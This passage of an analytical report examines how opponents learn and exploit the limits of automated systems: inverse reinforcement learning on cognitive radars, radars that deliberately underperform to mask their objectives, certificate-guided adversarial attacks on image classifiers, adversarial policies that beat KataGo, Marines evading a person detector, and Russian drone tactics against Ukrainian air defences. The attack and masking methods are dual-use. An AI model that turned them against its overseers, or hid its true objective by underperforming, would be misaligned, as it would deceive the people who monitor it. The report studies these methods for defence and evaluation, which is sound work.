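The basic theorem also assumes that the observer measures each response perfectly. With noisy measurements, a contradiction could come from the noise. Krishnamurthy therefore calculates the smallest adjustment that would make the data fit and compares it with the adjustments that noise alone could require. The observer can set the chance of wrongly rejecting an optimising radar to, say, 5 per cent. The observer can also change the probes from one batch to the next to reduce the chance that a radar that isn't optimising passes the test.

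Other methods only require watching. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radar that chases a moving target and positions itself to locate the target as precisely as possible. The target learns the radar's reward function with a small neural network, which it updates after every observation. The researchers then ran a radar on the learned reward and scored it on the true one. Its mean score was 924.78, against 423.49 for the best of three existing methods. The mean covers all training episodes, so part of the advantage comes from learning faster. Each episode covered 20 simulated seconds, which suggests this kind of inference could be quick enough to use during an engagement, but they tested only one kind of radar, in five runs. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*,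 applied a similar approach to data from a combat game and could distinguish three strategies they had defined beforehand.

All of this work makes generous assumptions about the observer. In the radar studies, the observer knows how its manoeuvres translate into the model's prices and can measure the settings the radar picks in response. Ghanem and colleagues assume that the radar behaves nearly optimally and that the general form of its reward function is known. A real radar may follow fixed rules, or an operator may override it, and a single inconsistent pair of responses fails Afriat's exact test. One measure of how close such data come to passing is the largest share of rounds that are consistent with each other, but computing it is NP-hard.

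A radar may also have more than one objective. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) argues that one utility function can't fully explain what cognitive radars do, because they often switch between modes or intentions. It proposes estimating several reward functions at once and sorting the observed behaviour among them. For an objective that drifts over time, Krishnamurthy describes algorithms that keep updating the estimate. A radar whose objective switches or drifts is like a weapon whose limit moves, and inferring either one takes more data.

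### Masking and what it costs

If a radar's behaviour reveals its objective, its designers can mask that objective by making the radar perform slightly worse than it could, so that an observer draws the wrong conclusion. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry proposed a way to do this against Afriat's test in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2021) and developed it further in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022). Berry works for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which helped fund the research, as did the US Army.

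When the radar responds optimally, its true utility function always passes the test, usually with some margin, meaning the smallest disturbance to the inequalities that would make it fail. A function with a large margin lies well inside the set that fits the data, where an observer who has to pick one function is likely to look. The designers choose a masking level η between 0 and 1, and the software searches for feasible responses that lose as little utility as possible while reducing the margin to at most (1 − η) times its original size. At η = 0 nothing changes, and at η = 1 the true function lies on the edge of the set.

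A radar can mislead an observer badly by giving up a little utility, because utility changes slowly near its maximum. Suppose the radar's utility is √b₁ + √b₂ and the prices are 0.2 and 0.1. The best response is about (1.67, 6.67). If the radar uses (2.5, 5) instead, it loses only 1.4 per cent of its utility. But an observer who assumes that the response is optimal, and that the utility is a weighted sum of square roots, would conclude that the first direction has 41 per cent more weight than the second, when the true weights are equal.

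The simulations in both papers used 50 random probes, with two directions in 2021 and four in 2022. The loss rose with the level of masking, and Pattanayak and colleagues describe it as small compared with the confusion masking causes. The loss also depended heavily on the objective. In the 2022 simulations, a radar that maximised a sum of squares needed a deviation about ten times smaller than one that maximised a sum of square roots. So a designer can't assume that masking will cause only a small loss in a particular weapon.

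The evidence about the observer's confusion is weaker than it seems. The papers plot the radar's loss against η, which the radar's designers set. An η of 0.9 means that the true function has a tenth of its original margin, not that the observer's predictions are 90 per cent worse or that jamming based on them would fail. Testing those effects would require letting the observer act on its mistaken estimate and measuring how much worse its predictions and jamming became.

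Pattanayak and colleagues come closer to this when they give the observer noisy measurements. The radar then adjusts its responses so that a statistical test is more likely to indicate, wrongly, that it isn't optimising anything. They set the tests to reject a truly optimising radar at most 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the time. The stricter the observer's standard for rejecting, the further the radar had to depart from its best response to cause the same confusion. Putting more weight on confusion increased both the test's errors and the radar's losses. In the extreme case, the radar gives the same response in every round, which hides its objective but gives up the benefit of adapting.

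Designers can mask a limit as well as an objective. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the radar deliberately exceeds its budget by the smallest amount that reduces the margin as far as required. In a simulation with 100 rounds and six waveform settings, more masking required larger budget violations. This is awkward for a verified weapon, because its guarantee may depend on staying within the budget, and exceeding it could take the weapon outside its verified envelope. The method in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* keeps the radar within its budget and sacrifices performance instead. That seems safer, provided engineers verify the weapon with the masking switched on.

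The harbour gun shows how the drawback can stay hidden. The faster gun needs 9 seconds per craft, but it could wait 4 seconds after each one. It would still stop four craft in 52 seconds, as its guarantee requires, and an observer timing it would conclude that it can't stop five. If five arrive, the gun can drop the pauses and stop them all in 45 seconds. But if its sensors miss the fifth craft until it has dealt with the other four at the slower pace, it has 8 seconds left and needs 9. Even if the gun stops all five, the opponent learns that it is faster than it looked. The pauses therefore gain the owner time, and the value of that time depends on how the owner uses it.

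Masking is harder against an observer who suspects it, because someone who knows the method would stop favouring the middle of the set and look more closely at its edge. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer is unaware of the masking and leave the other case to future work. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) provides a framework for that case. It models a game between two players with completely opposed interests, only one of whom knows the true objective. The informed player can mask the objective, and the other tries to infer it while playing. The paper derives formulas for both players' strategies, which account for the other side's reasoning. Until somebody applies such a model to the radar problem, the small losses in the masking papers are best read as the losses needed to fool an observer who isn't expecting masking.

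### Learning from a captured copy

An opponent that captures a working copy of a weapon's software can test it in a laboratory as often as it likes, without losing craft or alerting the owner. It could use the search for nearby failures by Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, described in the previous section. Masking is also less effective against such an opponent, because it can run the copy through situations that the owner would never have let it observe.

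Opponents can also try to recover the data used to train a captured model. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Military Academy, measures how much information image classifiers leak. The study's software generates images that strongly activate each of the classifier's outputs. A second AI model describes these images in words and guesses what the classifier is for. The software also uses the images to help train a copy of the classifier. The researchers combine four measures of leakage into one score and call anything below 55 per cent low risk and anything above 65 per cent high risk.

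A classifier for ten kinds of everyday object scored 69 per cent in one setup, while a different network design for the same task scored 56 per cent. For a classifier of five types of military vehicle, the score was only 41 per cent. Tuning the tools on the private training data, which most attackers wouldn't have, raised it to 46 per cent. The copied model recognised 23 to 26 per cent of the vehicles, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five equally common types.

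That result is only partly reassuring. The vehicle classifier was right only about 70 per cent of the time on new images, and Shumaker and colleagues attribute the lower leakage partly to this. A better classifier might leak more. Reconstructed images might also suggest which vehicles the engineers trained on, and so which ones they left out, but they don't show the conditions under which the weapon was tested, so they don't reveal its verified envelope. An opponent who already has the model would probably learn more about its limits by showing it pictures and recording its mistakes.

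## Controlled experiments: attacks guided by published guarantees and attacks on repaired systems

Researchers can attack software with and without using its guarantee, or before and after a repair, and compare how often they succeed. Some image classifiers issue a guarantee with every answer, which makes them useful for testing whether guarantees help attackers. Programs that play the board game Go are useful for testing repairs because each version can play thousands of games.

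### What a certificate guarantees

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Engineers can train a classifier to resist one kind of alteration, but attackers have usually found another. Researchers developed certificates to try to end that cycle. A certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no change smaller than a given size, called the certified radius, alters the classifier's output.

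Most of the experiments on certificates use a method called randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and answers with the most common class. If nearly all the noisy copies agree, a small deliberate change to the image cannot overturn the vote. The radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the share of copies in the winning class, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the share in the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.16.

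If there are only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to r = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses this version for software that checks whether a submitted image matches a stored one. The guarantee holds however the attacker constructs the change, provided the attacker can alter only the submitted image.

Researchers usually measure a change to an image by squaring the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. A change of size 0.64 could alter one of them by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.0115, which is just under three steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

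A certificate is in effect a verified envelope around a single image, and it is usually a conservative one.

### An attack that steps over the radius

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, asked whether an attacker could use these radii against the classifier that issues them. Their attacker wants the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, because small changes are harder to detect. The wrong answer must also come with a certificate, since a radius of zero would probably prompt a closer look. The attacker knows σ, sees how the noisy copies voted, and can calculate which small change to the image would shift the vote most, which is far more access than most outsiders have.

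In the first stage, the attacker looks up the certified radius at the current image. Any smaller change is certain to fail, so the attacker moves slightly beyond the radius, in the direction that most narrows the gap between the top two classes. If the predicted class is still the same, the attacker repeats this from the new position, avoiding any region that an earlier certificate ruled out.

The second stage begins once the answer changes. The altered image now has a certificate for the wrong class, so the attacker can move back towards the original by almost the full radius and be sure that the answer stays wrong. Each repetition makes the alteration to the image smaller.

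In an invented example, the answer changes just beyond a distance of 1, and each certificate covers 60 per cent of the true distance to that boundary. The attacker moves 5 per cent further than each certified radius, with a minimum move of 0.1. The first four moves reach 0.63, 0.86, 0.96 and 1.06. The attacker then moves back twice, each time by 95 per cent of the certified radius, to 1.03 and 1.01. An attacker who took fixed steps of 0.1 would need eleven moves, end at 1.1 and not know how far it was safe to retreat.

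The first stage is like reading the harbour gun's guarantee and skipping the waves that cannot work. In the second stage, the attacker benefits from a guarantee that the defender's software issues for the attacker's own altered image. The gun example had no equivalent of this second stage.

### How much the certificates helped

Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on three standard collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They compared it with four existing attacks that do not use certificates. Of these, PGD (projected gradient descent) came closest to matching it. PGD repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For each of the main attacks, they chose settings that gave small changes to the image with a success rate above 90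 per cent, or the highest success rate available if no setting reached 90 per cent.

| Images and noise level | Success: guided attack / PGD | Median size of change: guided / PGD | Median excess over certified radius: guided / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% |
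| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% |

The guided attack found smaller changes in every row. It was also faster, taking about half a second per image on CIFAR-10 at the lower noise level, compared with two seconds for PGD, and about 4 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 51. On the two simpler collections, the attacks had nearly equal success rates, so the sizes of their changes can be compared fairly. The guided attack's changes there were 7 to 15 per cent smaller, a modest advantage.

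The ImageNet changes look much smaller, but the guided attack failed far more often there. Cullen and colleagues computed the sizes only over successful attacks, which lowers the median for an attack that fails on the difficult images. The same problem affects their count of which attack found the smallest change. At the lower noise level on ImageNet, they credit the guided attack with the smallest change in 84 per cent of cases. But it succeeded on 63 per cent of the images and PGD on 82 per cent, so it could have found the smallest change on at most 77 per cent of the images that any attack defeated. The 84 per cent must leave out some images that only PGD defeated. An attacker who cares more about succeeding than about going unnoticed would do better with PGD on ImageNet.

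As the last column shows, even the guided attack typically needed a change 1.6 to 2.6 times the certified radius, either because the certificates were conservative or because the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked. The certified radius therefore may not mark where failures begin.

Cullen and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with MACER, a method intended to enlarge the radii. These classifiers used a different network from the main experiments, and their radii were about ten times smaller. At σ = 1.0 the guided attack succeeded on 59 per cent of images, against 98 per cent for PGD and 100 per cent for a simpler attack called DeepFool, and its median change was more than a hundred times the certified radius. A certificate that loose gives an attacker hardly any useful information. The guided attack again beat PGD when the certificates were constructed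 differently, with interval bound propagation, but Cullen and colleagues tried this only on a small digit classifier.

### The call for confidentiality

Cullen and colleagues conclude that owners should treat certificates as highly confidential. Hiding the radius alone would achieve little, since anyone who knows σ and how the noisy copies voted can calculate it. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class, without any figure for how strongly the copies agreed. An attacker could still build an imitation of the classifier and practise on it, but with much more effort. They left testing how well this works for later research.

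Hiding σ isn't enough either. The radius is proportional to σ, so an attacker who guesses 1.5 when the true value is 1.0 will calculate radii that are 50 per cent too large. Cullen and colleagues found that the attack still outperformed others with an estimated σ, and that an overestimate of 50 per cent sometimes led to even smaller changes. If a wrong radius can work as well as the right one, some of the attack's advantage may come from taking steps of a sensible length rather than from the proof.

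A year later, the same group (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argued in *Position* that certificates as they stand may offer more "security theater" than security, and that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. They accepted the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expected users to take the word "guarantee" too broadly and neglect other precautions. Paul Montague, who worked on both papers, is at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

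The advice to keep certificates secret has a drawback for the defender, because the attack can also be used to check how tight a certificate is. An owner who withholds certificates from everyone also withholds them from outside testers who might have found a weakness first. A later section considers whether secrecy is worth that loss for a weapon.

### Altered images with strong certificates

An attacker who does not need a small change can ignore the certified radius. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made changes much larger than this radius that still looked natural. The changes were smooth and kept the colour balance, so a person might see a slight difference in shading rather than the static that large changes usually produce. They also chose each change so that its noisy copies would be classified as the same wrong class.

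The classifier then issued a certificate for the wrong answer. It mislabelled one altered ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.24, when the original had received 0.13. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, altered images had an average radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for natural ones. The least restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer.

The figures reported by Ghiasi and colleagues only partly support their statement that their altered images received larger radii on average than natural ones. The statement holds at all four noise levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the averages are about equal at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 1.0 the altered images average 0.64, compared with 1.04 for natural ones. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found altered images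 with larger radii. Even with the smaller ImageNet radii, a defender could not have separated natural images from altered ones by looking for small radii.

Each of these certificates correctly guaranteed that small changes to the altered image would not change its label, but the label could still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which would certify everything and be useless. In their view, the only reliable signal at present is a missing certificate.

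Certificates also depend on how one measures a change. The radius of 0.64 in the earlier example covers a shift of two steps out of 255 in every colour value of a small photograph, but not a shift of three, which hardly anyone would notice. An attacker who can change every value slightly may escape a certificate that looks generous against an attacker who can change only a few. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports such a gap in its own results. The attacks it anticipates could reach a size of about 0.19 to 0.26, but its reported certificates have radii of 0.05 and 0.15.

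An attacker can leave a certified region by making a smaller change, so a guarantee for one size of attack does not necessarily cover smaller ones unless the engineers have checked them too. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a toy defence against attackers who add words to the end of a text. The defence deletes the last two tokens, the units in which a language model reads text. This always removes an addition of exactly two tokens, but if the attacker adds only one, the defence also deletes a token of the original text, and the result is different.

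The software that issues certificates can also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports that an attacker could make an earlier certifier approve outputs that were not robust.

Defenders can protect against larger changes, but this worsens performance on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tests a detector that flags suspicious images. Raising the declared protection radius from 0.05 to 0.5 increased false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4 to 32 per cent, even with a specially trained classifier. The paper recommends choosing the largest radius whose false alarm rate is tolerable. An opponent who knows how many false alarms a crew will tolerate could then estimate where the protection ends.

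*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute for smoothing certificates that needs less computation, and tests it on inputs that the researchers had already attacked. In that test, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the researchers could not calibrate the substitute for radii of 0.75 or more, so it certified nothing at those radii. Certifying nothing is safer than certifying wrongly, unless the attacker wants to leave the operator without certificates.

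### Repairs in Go

Go programs come with no certificates, so an attacker has to find the failure boundary by playing, much as an opponent with a captured copy of a weapon's software would. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its internal settings.

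The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Amateurs could beat the adversary. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which was about as strong as the original in normal play.

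The researchers next trained a new adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human. This time the training took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, partly because the adversary also had to beat versions that looked ahead.

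The newly exploited weakness predated the patch, since the same adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The first adversary could win without it by using an easier attack.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against such networks, and it then used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against a network using 4,096 visits.

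Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training a new adversary and then a version of KataGo that could beat it. The third replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness.

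In the table, the numbers in brackets are KataGo's visits per move, where the reports give them.

| Defence | Old attack's win rate before | Old attack's win rate after | New attack's win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 99.9% (no search) | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 97% (4,096) | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| The same training, to December 2023 | 97% (4,096) | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
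| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% (4,096) | A few per cent | 81% (512) and 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 97% (4,096), on the old network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Every defence stopped or nearly stopped the attack its designers already knew, but a newly trained adversary beat each one. The figures for new attacks are not all comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it looks further ahead. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 network lost 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits but only 27 per cent at 65,536. The transformer's low loss rate against the old adversary is also weak evidence that it is robust, since that adversary had trained against a different program.

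The adversaries that beat the defended programs needed fairly little computing. Against the nine-round defence, the one that won 81 per cent of games used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, and the one that won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits used 26 per cent. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which it could induce to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. The developers added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

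The rule against early passing held because a person could state exactly what KataGo must not do. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's web page, contrasts the passing trick, which the researchers could patch by hand, with the ring attack. Rings vary in size, position, and the stones inside them. People easily learn to defend against all of these, but KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on and still failed against others that look much the same to a person.

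Some of these results are encouraging for defenders. Blocking a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so a defender with better ways to find attacks could work through many more. The defences also made some attacks much harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning, whereas their own adversaries all trained against a frozen opponent.

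An opponent would rarely get to practise against a weapon that many times, but exploiting a weakness can take far less practice once somebody has found it. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings by hand. He then beat a leading KataGo-based program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, without access to its network. Other players have used the method against several other programs. The trained adversary transferred less well, winning 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two programs it had not trained against.

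Work since 2024 has not shown that retraining removes all of a system's weak spots. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's website, mentions that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025, more than two years after the first repair. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar problem in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. Successes at the original weak spot fell from 36,610 to 1,339, but a retrained attacker found a new weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes.

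### Marines against a person detector

The nearest military counterpart is an informal trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) recounts the trial from a book by Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI, who heard about it from Phil Root of DARPA. The trial was part of Squad X, a programme to support infantry squads with AI and autonomous systems, described in DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019).

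Engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and these five didn't look like people walking.

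The account does not make clear whether the eight came from the squad that had supplied the training data. If they did, they knew exactly what the detector had seen, and they would be a clear case of opponents who learned a system's assumptions and violated them within a day. But they may simply have guessed that a machine would not expect a moving box.

The trial is weak evidence in other ways too. The account is second-hand and omits how often the detector caught people who walked up normally, so there is no baseline. Eight misses in eight independent attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 31 per cent, and these attempts may not have been independent, since at least two of the Marines moved together. The detector was also based on only six days of data. Scharre told Task and Purpose that the result was no guide to what AI could do by 2023.

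## Field observation: Russian drones and missiles against Ukrainian air defences, 2022 to 2026

The Marines in DARPA's trial faced one robot on one day, and nobody was shooting at them. Russia has sent drones against Ukrainian air defences since autumn 2022 and has changed how they fly several times. Most of these defences have human crews, and nobody has published a guarantee for any of them. A machine gun on a truck, for example, has an engagement envelope because its range is limited, but that envelope is not verified. Observers can therefore learn from the war how attackers respond to a physical limit and roughly how long they take, but not whether a leaked proof helps them.

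### Above the machine guns

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed propeller drone that carries a warhead and explodes at its target. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. *Russian Shahed loitering munitions fight escalating ‘sword and shield’ battle*, by Fiorenza for the defence publisher Janes, reports a talk by the physicist Alexey Boyarski, who said that early in the war Russia launched up to ten of these drones a day and that they flew low, like cruise missiles. Ukraine set up 14,000 acoustic sensors to track the drones and shot at them with cheap weapons, including upgraded machine guns from the Second World War.

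Mobile teams carried such guns on pickup trucks. Their job was fairly easy while the drones kept to familiar routes. *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly* (The Kyiv Independent, spring 2025) reported that drones heading for Kyiv often followed the Dnipro river or the Odesa highway.

By then the drones were flying higher. Oleksiy, a gun team commander north-west of Kyiv who gave only his first name, told the newspaper that they could reach an altitude of about 2 km, while his Browning machine gun reaches about 1,800 m. In late May The Kyiv Independent summarised an interview in which Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force spokesman, described Russia's new tactic of flying the drones above 2 km, repeatedly changing their routes and then diving them onto their targets. A month later the drones were cruising at 2,500 to 2,800 m, according to Euromaidan Press' *Shahed drones now dive like missiles*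 (2025).

Boyarski attributed the climb to the guns, and the heights are consistent with that. But Ihnat also told the broadcaster DW that gunfire is effective only up to about 1 km (Kunyzkyj, 2025, *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?*). Russian planners who had found that limit by counting losses could have stopped the climb at a much lower height. They may instead have added a margin to the guns' published nominal range, or simply flown the drones as high as they would go.

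The Kyiv Independent counted 111 drones that got through Ukrainian air defences in February 2025, 404 in March and 424 in April, although Russia launched about a third fewer in April than in March. New jet engines can't be the main reason, though the newspaper attributed the increase mostly to them. Ukraine recorded only about 180 jet drones in all of 2025, according to a Ukrainian colonel quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*.

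Height probably explains part of the increase, but a lot else changed in 2025. Russia launched about 2,600 drones and missiles in January and 6,297 in July, and a Ukrainian missile system can handle only ten to twenty targets at once. Russia also fitted the drones with navigation antennas that are much harder to jam. On the Ukrainian side, Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) lists too few radars, too little training time and slow decisions by a rigid hierarchy. The published figures don't separate these causes.

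### What the drones filmed

There is better evidence that Russia watched the defences than that it measured their limits. Oleksiy said that operators steer a few of the drones live: "They film our positions, see us, and record us". Later drones try to fly around his team. The coordinator of several such teams told The Kyiv Independent that some Shaheds carry Starlink satellite terminals, which connect them to pilots in Russia.

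Other accounts agree about the video link. A speaker in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* said that Shaheds transmit video to Russia, exchange data with each other in flight and can take commands from a distant operator. The Economist had earlier reported that a note hidden inside a drone, possibly by a sympathetic Russian engineer, described a control system that sends footage through the messaging app Telegram. Euromaidan Press adds that the Russians learned more about where the defences were, and how to avoid them or draw their fire with decoys.

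The claim that Russia plans routes from the recordings is partly an inference by the crews, who see where the next drones fly. The inference is reasonable, but the crews also noticed a change that would not require an observer in Russia. Some drones now manoeuvre when a searchlight comes on, which Oleksiy thinks may be new programming.

The recordings also show where a gun is, but a crew can make a recording useless by driving somewhere else. Russia didn't need a camera to learn the range of a Browning, which a crew can do little to change.

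### Very low flight and interceptor drones

Ukraine next turned to interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase attacking drones and ram them. One costs around $5,000, while an anti-aircraft missile can cost up to $1 million, according to figures from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces that Kunyzkyj cites. A Ukrainian colonel reported successful interceptions in February 2025, but production remained small. By late June, Come Back Alive, one of the charities buying interceptors, had counted 17 Shaheds and 30 decoys intercepted since March.

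In February 2026, a year after those first successes, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, roughly one for every four sorties. They accounted for over 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down in and around Kyiv. Kyiv Post's *Shaheds Now Hug the Ground, Ukraine Expands Anti-Drone Shield* attributes these figures to Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief.

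Over the same winter, the share of all drones and missiles that Ukraine stopped rose from 80.2 per cent in December to 89.9 per cent in March, even though Russia launched a record number in March. For drones alone, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) put the March figure above 90 per cent. Interceptors were one improvement, and fighter pilots and helicopter crews were also getting better results.

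Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptors shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Russia launched only about 6,500 long-range attack drones that month, so most of the 33,000 must have been other types.

As the interceptors spread, some Shaheds began flying low again. In late January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, wrote that the Russians had started flying them at about 10 m under manual control to avoid signal detection, according to Gwara Media. On 3 March Syrskyi called flying at extremely low altitudes a new tactic.

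Very low flight was only partly new. Oleksiy had seen Shaheds at 100 m in spring 2025, when others were already flying above his gun's reach. A drone that low is easy to hit but hard to find, and his team had five or six seconds to spot it, aim and fire. So Russia was using both heights, and each caused trouble for a different part of the defence. Ukraine's results still improved in March, which suggests that very low flight was either uncommon or not much help, but the published rates don't distinguish drones by height.

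### Jet engines

Most interceptor drones can't reliably chase a drone that flies faster than 300 km/h because their batteries run out first, according to a Ukrainian squadron commander's interview cited in Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*. The older Shahed flies at about 185 km/h. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) puts the speed of Russia's jet versions, the Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5, at around 400 km/h, and other Ukrainian sources give figures up to 700 km/h.

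*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Beskrestnov counted 300 for June and over 2,500 for August. By August, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was building about 3,000 a month.

Many jets also flew higher than the Shaheds had. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said in September that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 fly in at an altitude of 7 to 10 km, while the short-range guns and missiles that had shot down large numbers of Shaheds reach about 5 km (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses*, 2026).

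Russia's jet drones exploit a gap in Ukraine's cheaper defences, but larger missiles can still hit them. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Euromaidan Press that for a conventional air-defence system, a jet drone is just another target, much like a cruise missile. However, Ukraine doesn't have the money or the supply to fire an expensive missile at each of several thousand drones a month.

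Colonel Artem Skurativskyi, a Ukrainian air-defence officer, believes Ukraine's success against the older Shaheds pushed Russia to develop the jet-powered drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi also describe these drones as Russia's response, after interceptors had gained the advantage in May.

The dates support only part of this. Russia launched about 1,400 jet drones between January and mid-June, or some 250 a month, so June's 350 was a modest rise and the jump came in July. Jet drones also came before the defence they now get past, since Oleksiy's team tracked a Shahed at 477 km/h in March 2025, when Ukraine had hardly any interceptors. Interceptors may have persuaded Russia to build many more jet drones, but the timing also depended on how fast factories could make them. Beskrestnov noted that Russia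 was launching the August drones practically straight from the production line, so it might not have been able to launch 1,500 in March even if it had wanted to.

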